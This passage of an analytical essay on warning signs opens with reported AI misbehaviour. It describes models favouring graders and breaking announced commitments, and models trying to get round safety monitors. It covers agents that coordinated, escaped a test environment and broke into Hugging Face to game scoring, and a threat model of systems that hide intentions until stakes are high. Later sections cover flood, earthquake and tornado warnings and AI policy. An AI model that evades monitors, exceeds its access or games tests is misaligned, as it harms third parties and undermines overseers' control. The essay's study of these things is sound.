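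The tendency also appeared in trivial matters, such as which style of quotation mark to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and none of these versions had safety training, so the figures don't apply to any product people could use.

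Højmark and colleagues can't tell from this experiment why a model follows its grader. It may pursue a high score for its own sake, or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. If it is protecting another aim, it would have no reason to keep following graders once they could no longer affect it. A model that pursued only the score might also behave unpredictably without a grader, but its focus on the score would have shown much earlier, as o3's did.

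### Promises that depend on the game

Behaviour can also change with the incentives, even when nobody is grading. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five AI agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Agents lost nothing by making an announcement and did not have to follow it.

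Claude Opus 4.6 did what it had announced all 1,000 times in a game where the reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its chance of breaking an announcement in that game is 0.3%. In another game, where everyone loses unless at least one player accepts a loss to save the group, Claude broke 61.9% of its announcements. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% in the least-effort game to 96.7% in a game where diners split the bill and each is tempted to order something expensive.

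In the restaurant game, more than 90% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. In the game that needs a volunteer, under 5% did, and the model mostly seemed to change its plan after the others' announcements. The plans are text that the model produced, so they may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

Breaking an announcement wasn't always harmful. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick repeatedly announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, which left everyone at the table better off. Models also changed with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second.

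These games are very different from a contest for real power, and a model may treat them as games. But they show that a model's perfect record in one situation can be a poor guide to how it acts in a slightly different one, even with the same model, players and rules about announcements.

### When the future gets shorter

The swindler who repays small loans has a reason to stop repaying once no more loans are coming. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma to test how AI models respond to a similar change. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. After each round, the match ends with probability p.

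Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect and never forgives you afterwards. If you always cooperate, you can expect 3/p points. If you always defect, you get 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after it, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperating is better when

3/p > 5 + (1 − p)/p, which means p < 1/2

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. At 25%, a player earns an average of 12 points by always cooperating and 8 by always defecting. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3, so a player who cares only about points should defect against a partner it would have cooperated with in a longer match.

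Many of the models discussed in their explanations how long the match was likely to last and what sort of opponent they faced, but they acted on this differently. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited opponents that cooperated too readily. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, even in hostile tournaments where this was disastrous for them.

The models were small by today's standards, and they were instructed to maximise their score, so a model that defected was following its instructions. The relevant finding is that models from different companies can differ a great deal in how they respond to the end of a relationship. A tester who watched only the early rounds of long matches would probably miss this difference.

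### Good behaviour in new situations

Good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI built two new tests after it finished training Astra. In the first, a safety monitor has just blocked one of the model's actions. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the monitor in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the model meets an ordinary barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file. Sol looked for a way round the barrier 64% of the time, and Astra 19%.

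A third test gave models a tempting way to cheat on extremely hard cybersecurity problems by attacking a system they had no permission to access. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on situations designed to resemble this test, though it penalised cheating in other tasks. If so, Astra had learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

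A similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute gave a less comforting result. Its researchers put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and took malicious actions, such as attacking simulated open-source projects unrelated to the challenge. It did this far less often, in 2 of 500 runs, when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly and it didn't have to infer the boundary.

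It's hard to know how alarming this is, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test makes it look worse than it is. Evaluation awareness can therefore hide bad behaviour in one test and produce it in another. That explanation isn't entirely reassuring, because a model can be mistaken about what is real. The institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

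*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's gains look like the result of fixing one kind of misbehaviour after another without changing the underlying tendency. One reason it gives is that minor flags were almost as common as before, but OpenAI's current figures don't support that, since 13.6% of Astra's tasks received a minor flag, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. The British result is better evidence for the post's view. Astra got a perfect score on a test OpenAI had built around the temptation to cheat on hard cybersecurity problems, but it misbehaved in 12% of runs in a related situation that someone else had designed.

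OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of cases. But it also warned that the trained model might simply have become better at recognising tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did damage outside a test. OpenAI was testing how well they could find security flaws, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The models got out, attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

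OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reached a similar view of how it began. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Many had decided their problems were impossible and were looking for a way to cheat the scoring system.

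The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

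There were signs before OpenAI's agents broke out. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another, and by the end of the month some had obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company took that system offline and rebuilt it, but by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages through it again. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them.

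OpenAI had about six weeks of lead time if the unauthorised internet access in late May was enough to justify stopping the tests, and roughly a week if it took the outage to justify that. Either would have been long enough to pause internal tests, so OpenAI had a usable warning and didn't use it. Hugging Face had no warning, because it heard about the danger a week after the agents had finished.

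CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* mentions incidents at Anthropic similar to those at OpenAI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

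### Who is missing from the list

These incidents and experiments are good evidence that some AI systems misbehave when little is at stake. They can't show how many systems would misbehave only when the stakes were high, because a system waiting for high stakes would not have caused an incident.

The list of incidents can get shorter while the danger grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of 100 AI systems are trustworthy, 20 have a hidden aim and act on it whenever they can, and 10 have a hidden aim but wait to act on it. The developers find the 20 that act and retrain them until they stop causing trouble. If 10 of these become trustworthy and the other 10 learn to wait, the incidents stop, but the number of waiting systems doubles from 10 to 20.

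The July break-in is also some evidence that the agents involved were not waiting for a chance to pursue a large hidden aim. A system doing that would have little reason to risk exposure for a better test score. Hundreds of agents took that risk, which is consistent with systems that pursue their immediate goal and disregard boundaries along the way. The incident is much weaker evidence about their successors, which OpenAI has trained and tested with it in mind.

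### Were these warning shots?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. OpenAI itself used the term for the July break-in. People disagree about whether the break-in revealed a larger danger, and about whether anyone should have needed it to recognize that danger.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that clear warnings will come at all. They argue that an AI system weak enough to be harmless may never do anything unmistakably alarming. Each escape attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last, so people would treat it as old news until one succeeded. A system far more capable than people would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any obvious disaster would come from a weaker system, and people could easily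 draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

They also doubt that developers could learn much from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable cause to particular wires and materials, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

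Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier signs as more or less "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. In August, OpenAI paused some model development, partly to make sure that it could monitor its models. It began monitoring all tool use by Astra models inside the company, and required these models to pass new alignment tests before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. It also told two members of Congress that it was developing automated ways to shut its models down. Someone who thinks the warning worked can point to these changes and to Astra's better results. They should also expect similar incidents to become rarer, and OpenAI to catch them in hours instead of eight days.

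But OpenAI released Astra, which it calls its most capable model, about six weeks after announcing the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see new safeguards around ever more capable models as the kind of inadequate response they predicted. They would expect later incidents to involve more competent agents and cause less surprise, and would not expect the most dangerous system to give any sign beforehand.

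Others think that nobody should need a warning shot. Carlsmith's argument about foreseeable evidence supports this view, because it implies that anyone who already expected AI agents to break out of a test at some point should have taken most of that evidence into account before July. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they think the case for halting frontier AI development was already strong. Someone with this view would expect the next incident to change their mind very little, and would pay more attention to gradual trends, such as whether models keep getting better at recognising tests and at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning.

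People who doubt that AI will try to take over can read the same events as attempts to pass a test by methods that went too far. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models pushing too hard to finish a task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Its monitor has a separate category for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and outside artificial tests every flag in that category has been a false alarm. A sceptic would expect future incidents to stay close to the assigned task, and to become less common as developers state the rules more clearly and isolate their tests better. The British result, in which a clearer rule cut misconduct from 12% to 0.4%, fits this prediction.

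The sceptics have the better explanation of what happened in July, but that doesn't settle how bad the next incident could be. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no goal beyond a test score, and a more capable system with wider access could do far more harm by pursuing a score just as eagerly. Catching a model carrying out a plan unrelated to its task would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Years without such a case would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a system capable of such a plan to avoid being caught.

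Falling rates of misbehaviour would be more informative if models were also becoming easier to monitor, but Astra became harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls less frequent misbehaviour and better concealment "exactly the scary combination". The lower rates could mean that the model was improving or that it was learning to wait, but better concealment is more likely if it was learning to wait.

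## What a warning is worth, and when to act without one

A developer who can't tell whether a model has improved or has only learned to delay bad behavior still has to decide how much protection to pay for. People who live on a fault or beside a river face the same kind of decision. A warning helps them decide only if it arrives in time and would lead them to act differently.

### A flood barrier

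Suppose a shop beside a river has a 2% chance of flooding this winter, and a flood would cost the owner £1,000. A barrier costs £10 to fit for the winter and stops nine floods in ten. If she does nothing, her expected cost is 2% of £1,000, or £20. If she fits the barrier in the autumn, she pays £10 and still has a 0.2% chance of losing £1,000, so her expected cost is £12.

She could instead watch a gauge upstream and fit the barrier only if the water there passes a certain mark. Suppose that this gives her a usable warning before a share u of floods, and a false alarm in 5% of winters without a flood. Her expected cost is then

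10 × (0.02u + 0.98 × 0.05) + 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9u) = 20.49 − 17.8u

The first part is what she spends on barriers, and the second is the damage from floods that a barrier fails to stop or that come without a usable warning.

| What the owner does | Spending on the barrier | Expected flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| Fits the barrier in autumn | £10 | £2 | £12 |
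| Waits, with usable warning of 80% of floods | £0.65 | £5.60 | £6.25 |
| Waits, with usable warning of 20% of floods | £0.53 | £16.40 | £16.93 |

Waiting costs the same as fitting the barrier in autumn when u is about 48%. If u is lower, she should fit it without waiting for a sign.

The break-even point depends on how likely a flood still is when the gauge gives no warning. The barrier is worth £10 whenever the chance of a flood is above 1.1%, because it then prevents more than £10 of expected damage. If the gauge catches 80% of floods, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a flood from 2% to 0.4%, and she can leave the barrier off. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to 1.7%, so she would fit the barrier whatever the gauge showed, and the gauge is worth nothing to her. The better gauge saves her £5.75 compared with acting in autumn, so that is the most she should pay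 for it.

False alarms matter much less here. With the better gauge, about three-quarters of warnings are false, but they add only 49p to her expected cost. Waiting would keep its advantage until false alarms occurred in about 64% of safe winters.

She also doesn't need to be nearly sure of a flood. A warning from the better gauge raises the probability of one to only about 25%, but that is far above 1.1%. If she insisted on being at least 50% sure before acting, she would ignore the gauge and her expected cost would go back to £20. By the p/y bound, she could expect to become that sure in at most 4% of winters.

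### Dear or reversible protection

Early protection can cost more than late protection. If the barrier blocks the shop's entrance all winter and costs the owner another £5 in lost trade, acting in autumn costs £17. Waiting is then better as long as the gauge gives usable warning of at least 20% of floods. In other cases, late protection costs more. If everyone on the street wants a barrier on the same day and the price rises to £30, waiting is better only if the gauge gives usable warning of at least 54% of floods.

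Early action becomes more attractive if she can undo part of it. Suppose she hires the barrier, and the hire company refunds £6 after a winter without a flood. Acting in autumn then costs only £6.12. She would get the same refund after a false alarm, so waiting also becomes slightly cheaper, but the break-even still rises from 48% to 79%. Someone who fears that a precaution will prove unnecessary can therefore look for a version that is easy to cancel.

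### The value of waiting to learn

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed it for decisions that people can't reverse, such as whether to develop a wild area.

Suppose that a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley for good. The dam would bring a net benefit of 2 in its first decade. After that, its net benefit will be either 12 or −8, with equal chances, depending on how much people come to value the valley. If the government builds now, it can expect

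2 + ½ × 12 − ½ × 8 = 4

The dam would pay for itself on average, but the government should still wait. If it waits ten years and finds out what the valley is worth, it can build only in the good case. It gives up the first decade's benefit and can expect ½ × 12, or 6.

The advantage comes entirely from learning before the decision. If the government had to decide in ten years without knowing any more, waiting would be worth only ½ × 12 − ½ × 8, or 2, and it should build at once. The option value is therefore 6 − 2, or 4. It disappears if the information will come only after the last chance to act. The shop owner is in the same position when her gauge rarely gives a usable warning, because she learns of most floods only once the water is in the shop.

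Option value favours delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. People sometimes cite it as a reason to delay precautions, but in the valley the step that is harder to reverse is building the dam, so the argument supports caution. In other cases, that step may be the precaution itself, such as an expensive sea wall with no other use, and the argument then supports waiting.

### Seconds or certainty

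With earthquake alerts, people must choose between more time and more certainty. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the most warning that a perfect system could give. They assumed that it could immediately detect an earthquake's location and current size, but could not predict how much further the earthquake would grow. For San Francisco, the choice was between about 48 seconds of warning and 8 seconds with more certainty.

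Strong shaking requires an earthquake that is either very close or very large, and a large one takes time to develop. In the San Francisco scenario, a fault starts to rupture off the coast of northern California, and the rupture runs south towards the city until it reaches magnitude 8. After 20 seconds it is magnitude 7, but if it stopped there, the city would probably feel only light shaking, with an acceleration of 2% of gravity. The system can't forecast very strong shaking, at 20% of gravity, until about 67 seconds after the start. Users who wanted an alert at 5% of gravity would get 33 seconds of warning, and those who chose 10% would get 19 seconds.

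When the 48-second alert goes out, the earthquake is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8, so most people who take cover will find they didn't need to.

Lowering the alert threshold doesn't give people more warning everywhere. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed Turkey's magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 2023 and found that, very near the epicentre, alerts for weak shaking would have arrived at almost the same time as alerts for stronger shaking. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* considered alerts only for strong shaking, with a threshold of 10% of gravity, and found that fewer than 1% of the affected sites could typically expect any warning.

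In a second study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes to find how accurate alerts could be if the system knew the final size of every earthquake from the start. Even with perfect knowledge of an earthquake, the shaking at a given place is uncertain by about a factor of two. The researchers considered a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of gravity and who acts only when the probability of such shaking is high enough.

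| Probability of damaging shaking at which the user acts | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

A user who waits to act until damage is more likely than not will fail to act before most damaging shaking, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Each small earthquake is unlikely to cause damaging shaking, but there are so many that those that do make up most of the damaging cases.

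How many false alarms a user should accept depends on r, the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. Minson and colleagues calculate the share of preventable costs that alerts save as

saving = [1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1)

where f is the number of false alarms for each correct alert and m is the number of missed earthquakes for each correct alert. Diving under a desk costs almost nothing. If r is 100, a person who acts at a probability of 50% saves 28% of the preventable costs, but one who acts at 5% saves 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false.

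The result is different for a printer whose presses will jam in strong shaking. A jam costs $1,000 and an orderly shutdown costs $200, so r is only 5. If the presses jam at the same level of shaking, the formula gives a saving of about 20% if the printer shuts down at a 50% probability of a jam, and 24% at 10%. At 5%, the saving falls to about 4%, because false alarms cancel nearly all the benefit. The printer should act when the probability of a jam is above $200/$1,000, or 20%. For a nuclear power station, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, the alerts may be useless.

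Many people who receive an earthquake warning could start with a step that causes little disruption. The seismologist Men-Andrin Meier, quoted by USGS, suggests that people slow trains, put down chemicals and saws, and back away from warehouse racks before anyone knows how strong the shaking will be. A train operator can resume normal speed a minute later if the earthquake stops growing.

### Tornado warnings

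Americans have had far more practice with tornado warnings, with about 1,400 reported tornadoes a year. The National Weather Service aims to give at least 13 minutes' warning on average, cover at least 72% of tornado activity, and keep false alarms to at most 71% of warnings. From 2011, it met its false-alarm goal in nine years out of twelve but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025).

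These goals conflict. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but they will then give shorter warnings and miss more tornadoes. The flood example suggests that a service which meets its false-alarm goal but misses the other two may be too cautious about issuing warnings, since sheltering is usually a small inconvenience compared with being caught in the open.

The official lead time is also easy to misread. The service divides each tornado's path into one-minute segments and averages their warning times, counting any segment not covered by a warning as zero. If forecasters issue a warning just as a 20-minute tornado touches down, its average lead time is nearly 10 minutes, although people where it landed had none. Bewley and colleagues also criticise the service's parent agency for having no official measure of whether better warnings reduce deaths.

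Outside researchers found that after the service installed Doppler radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths in a tornado fell by about 45%. Casualties fall as the lead time grows to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer warnings have killed more people than similar ones with no warning. This may be because people stop sheltering when nothing happens for a while, or because the most violent storms are the easiest to spot early.

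False alarms seem to weaken people's response to tornado warnings, although Dow and Cutter's hurricane study found no such effect on evacuation. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the country where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, other things being equal. However, in surveys, the actual rate in people's own county predicted how they responded to warnings but not how high they believed the rate to be.

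For anyone who issues warnings to other people, a false alarm that costs almost nothing on the day can be expensive later, because it can make people less likely to act on the next warning. Suppose the river gauge detects 80% of floods but, after earlier false alarms, shop owners are only 50% likely to act on its warnings. The expected cost of waiting then rises from £6.25 to about £13.10, more than the cost of fitting the barrier in autumn.

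Forecasters could partly avoid this problem by giving the probability of a tornado instead of a simple warning. A hospital that needs an hour to move patients could act at 10%, while a family with a cellar could wait for 40%. By one estimate, such a system would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year, counting both lives and time spent sheltering.

Longer forecasts are also becoming possible. *2025 In a Flash*, a report by the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes a system that can give up to two hours' notice. In March 2025, forecasters used it to alert emergency services in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. Two hours may be too long for a family to sit in a cellar, but emergency services can use the time to get crews and shelters ready.

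### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice over AI, with much less data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected when a serious danger arrives.

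The report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, summarises the evidence without recommending policies. It also gives a reason to doubt that waiting will settle the matter. As models get better at recognising tests, developers could miss dangerous abilities, so the tests may become less reliable as the risk grows.

Acting too early and waiting too long can both be hard to reverse. A bad law may stay in force for years because companies and officials have organised themselves around it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can never recall them. The value of keeping options open therefore doesn't favour acting early or waiting in general, and people have to judge which step they could reverse in each case.

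Some people want strong evidence before governments impose costly rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A group of seventeen researchers took a similar view that year, but only for policies that commit a government heavily.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government that demands proof before acting may make the proof harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

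Their solution is to treat two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, such as by banning its release. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost much less.

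They list fifteen such measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting systems down. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute for studying AI. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to be open about their safety plans and to report incidents.

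The flood example supports their distinction. If better monitoring raised the share of floods with a usable warning from 20% to 80%, it would be worth up to £5.75 to the shop owner, and she could justify buying it without proof that a flood was coming. It would be worth much less if it raised the share only to 40%, because she would still have to fit the barrier in autumn. Incident reports and registers can make known problems visible to governments, but they will help less with an AI system that behaves well until it has power.

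Developers might object that process rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do many of the things these rules require. They accept that the information companies provide could lead to stricter rules, but only if it persuaded policymakers that such rules were needed. This is a good answer to someone who fears rules without evidence, but it is less reassuring to a small company that would have to do the paperwork, or to anyone who expects policymakers to misread the information.

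They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. That history is a fair reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere. The seventeen researchers themselves supported work on incident reporting and monitoring.

### Promises that wait for a sign

Many AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, a compromise between acting now and waiting. A developer promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the developer would strengthen its security and monitor use in real time. Such a promise requires little of the developer until a model reaches that level, so it appeals to people who disagree about how likely the danger is.

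Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the promises in them depend on a model's level of ability or risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks as they stood at the start of 2026. OpenAI's called for it to halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until safeguards met a set standard. Meta's called for it to stop development at its highest level of risk and to withhold release at the level below. Anthropic had safety standards for models up to its third level but had not yet defined the fourth. Most of these commitments were voluntary, although laws in the European Union and California had begun to require some of the same practices.

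The frameworks mostly use abilities as triggers, and only a few list misalignment or loss of control among the risks they cover. Using abilities as triggers partly avoids the King Lear problem, because developers don't have to know a model's intentions to find out that it can write dangerous software. But a model that recognised the test could hide its abilities, and developers might also fail to bring an ability out.

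An if-then commitment works like the shop owner's plan to watch the gauge, so it is worth having only if the sign usually comes in time. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards it has promised, and its models take eight months to go from the alert level to a dangerous one. If a model reaches the alert level just after a test, the company won't notice for three months, which leaves five months to do six months' work. To avoid this, it could set the alert level lower, test more often or build the safeguards before it needs them.

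Some frameworks include such a margin. Google's, for example, has early-warning tests with alert levels below the dangerous ones. In 2025 several companies also strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. This is close to acting without a sign, since the company acts unless it has good evidence of safety. It protects better than a margin does against a danger that tests might miss.

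A timely sign is useless if nobody responds to it. OpenAI had several signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it let the tests continue. Bengio and colleagues found little outside checking of whether companies follow their frameworks, and the frameworks rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, although regulators of aviation and nuclear power do. A developer also has a commercial reason to decide that an ambiguous result falls just short of the threshold for action.

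### Acting on unreliable probabilities

The shop owner knew that the chance of a flood was 2%, but nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe that well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or by calculating it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can with asteroids. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and there is no reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting other events spent months trying to persuade each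 other. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the other forecasters, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, though one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But such rare events affect the scores so little that, under one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Under another, it would take about a trillion.

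Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions based on guesses about extinction are illegitimate, because a government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept. They add that restrictions would hurt some people more than others, for example those who benefit from openly available models. Some advocates of restriction reply that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

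Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against the numbers, but a government can't learn from it what to do instead. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own position. The essay asserts that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a confident claim about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high.

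Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is. People who never agreed to a risk may also think the developers creating it owe them a justification.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that urgent research and some precautions can be justified without a precise estimate of the risk. It says even a 1% chance that people will build a technology within ten years that they can't be confident of surviving is enough, though it doesn't specify which precautions to take. A commenter objected that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. If true, this would matter a great deal, because the less effective a precaution is, the more likely the loss must be to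 justify it. A precaution that costs 10 and prevents 90% of a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 1.1%, but if it prevents only 5%, the chance has to be above 20%.

The same arithmetic shows when disagreement about the probability matters. If a precaution costs 10 and works 90% of the time, the AI experts' median of 3% justifies it, but the forecasters' 0.38% does not. If it cost 1, both medians would justify it, and if it cost 100, neither would. So people can agree on cheap measures, such as incident reporting, without agreeing on the probability. They can't settle whether to halt AI development for a long time this way, because a halt would be very expensive and its supporters think the possible loss is far more than ten times the cost, the ratio in the last example.

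Another of the essay's readers pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. People who forecast extinction usually don't make clear what precautions they assume. Someone might put the chance of extinction from an asteroid near zero because they expect people to deflect any asteroid that threatens Earth. That low figure would not be a good reason to cancel the work on deflection.

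## How hazards are made to show themselves earlier

A shop owner with a better flood gauge still depends on the signs the river happens to produce. With some hazards, people can build in a warning sign. Engineers have done this for gas leaks, concrete beams and the pipes of nuclear power stations, and road engineers have learned to use a sign that already existed.

### A smell added to gas

On 18 March 1937, nobody noticed natural gas building up in a school in New London, Texas, because it had no smell. When an employee switched on an electric sander, the gas exploded and the building collapsed. ASME's *Meter-type Gas Odorizer* puts the death toll at 294, though other counts are lower. According to *Natural gas explosion kills nearly 300 at Texas school* (2009), the school had stopped buying gas from a supplier and tapped an oil company's line to save money.

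People already knew how to make a gas leak noticeable. An abstract from AAFS (2016), the American forensic science academy, describes a 1931 study in which the US Bureau of Mines compared possible warning agents, including some that sting the eyes or cause sneezing. Many were too toxic or corrosive to use. Foul-smelling ethyl mercaptan was the best at prompting people to complain of leaks. The day after the explosion, Texas proposed a law requiring an odorant, and AOGHS, an oil and gas history society, reports that other states quickly followed.

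The smell added to natural gas gives early warning because people notice it long before the gas can explode. Natural gas burns only when it makes up at least about 5% of the air, and American rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect it at a fifth of that level. Suppose a leak fills a closed room at a steady rate and would make the air explosive after 100 minutes. Someone in the room can smell it after 20 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes to open the windows and get out.

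The first odorizers let the chemical evaporate into the gas stream, and most worked poorly because the flow and pressure kept changing. In a later design, a modified gas meter drove a small pump. ASME largely credits odorizers for the reputation for safety that natural gas had by the end of the Second World War. A reputation is weaker evidence than a measured fall in explosions, and gas equipment probably improved in those years too. The smell also doesn't warn people who are asleep, and nobody notices it in a basement that no one enters.

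### Beams that sag before they fall

Concrete withstands squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched. Bending a beam squeezes its top and stretches its bottom, so builders put steel bars near the bottom. With a moderate amount of steel, the bars yield first, stretching a long way with little extra load. The beam sags and wide cracks open while it still holds up the floor. Too much steel can make the beam stronger but more dangerous, because the concrete at the top crushes first and the beam can fail with almost no warning.

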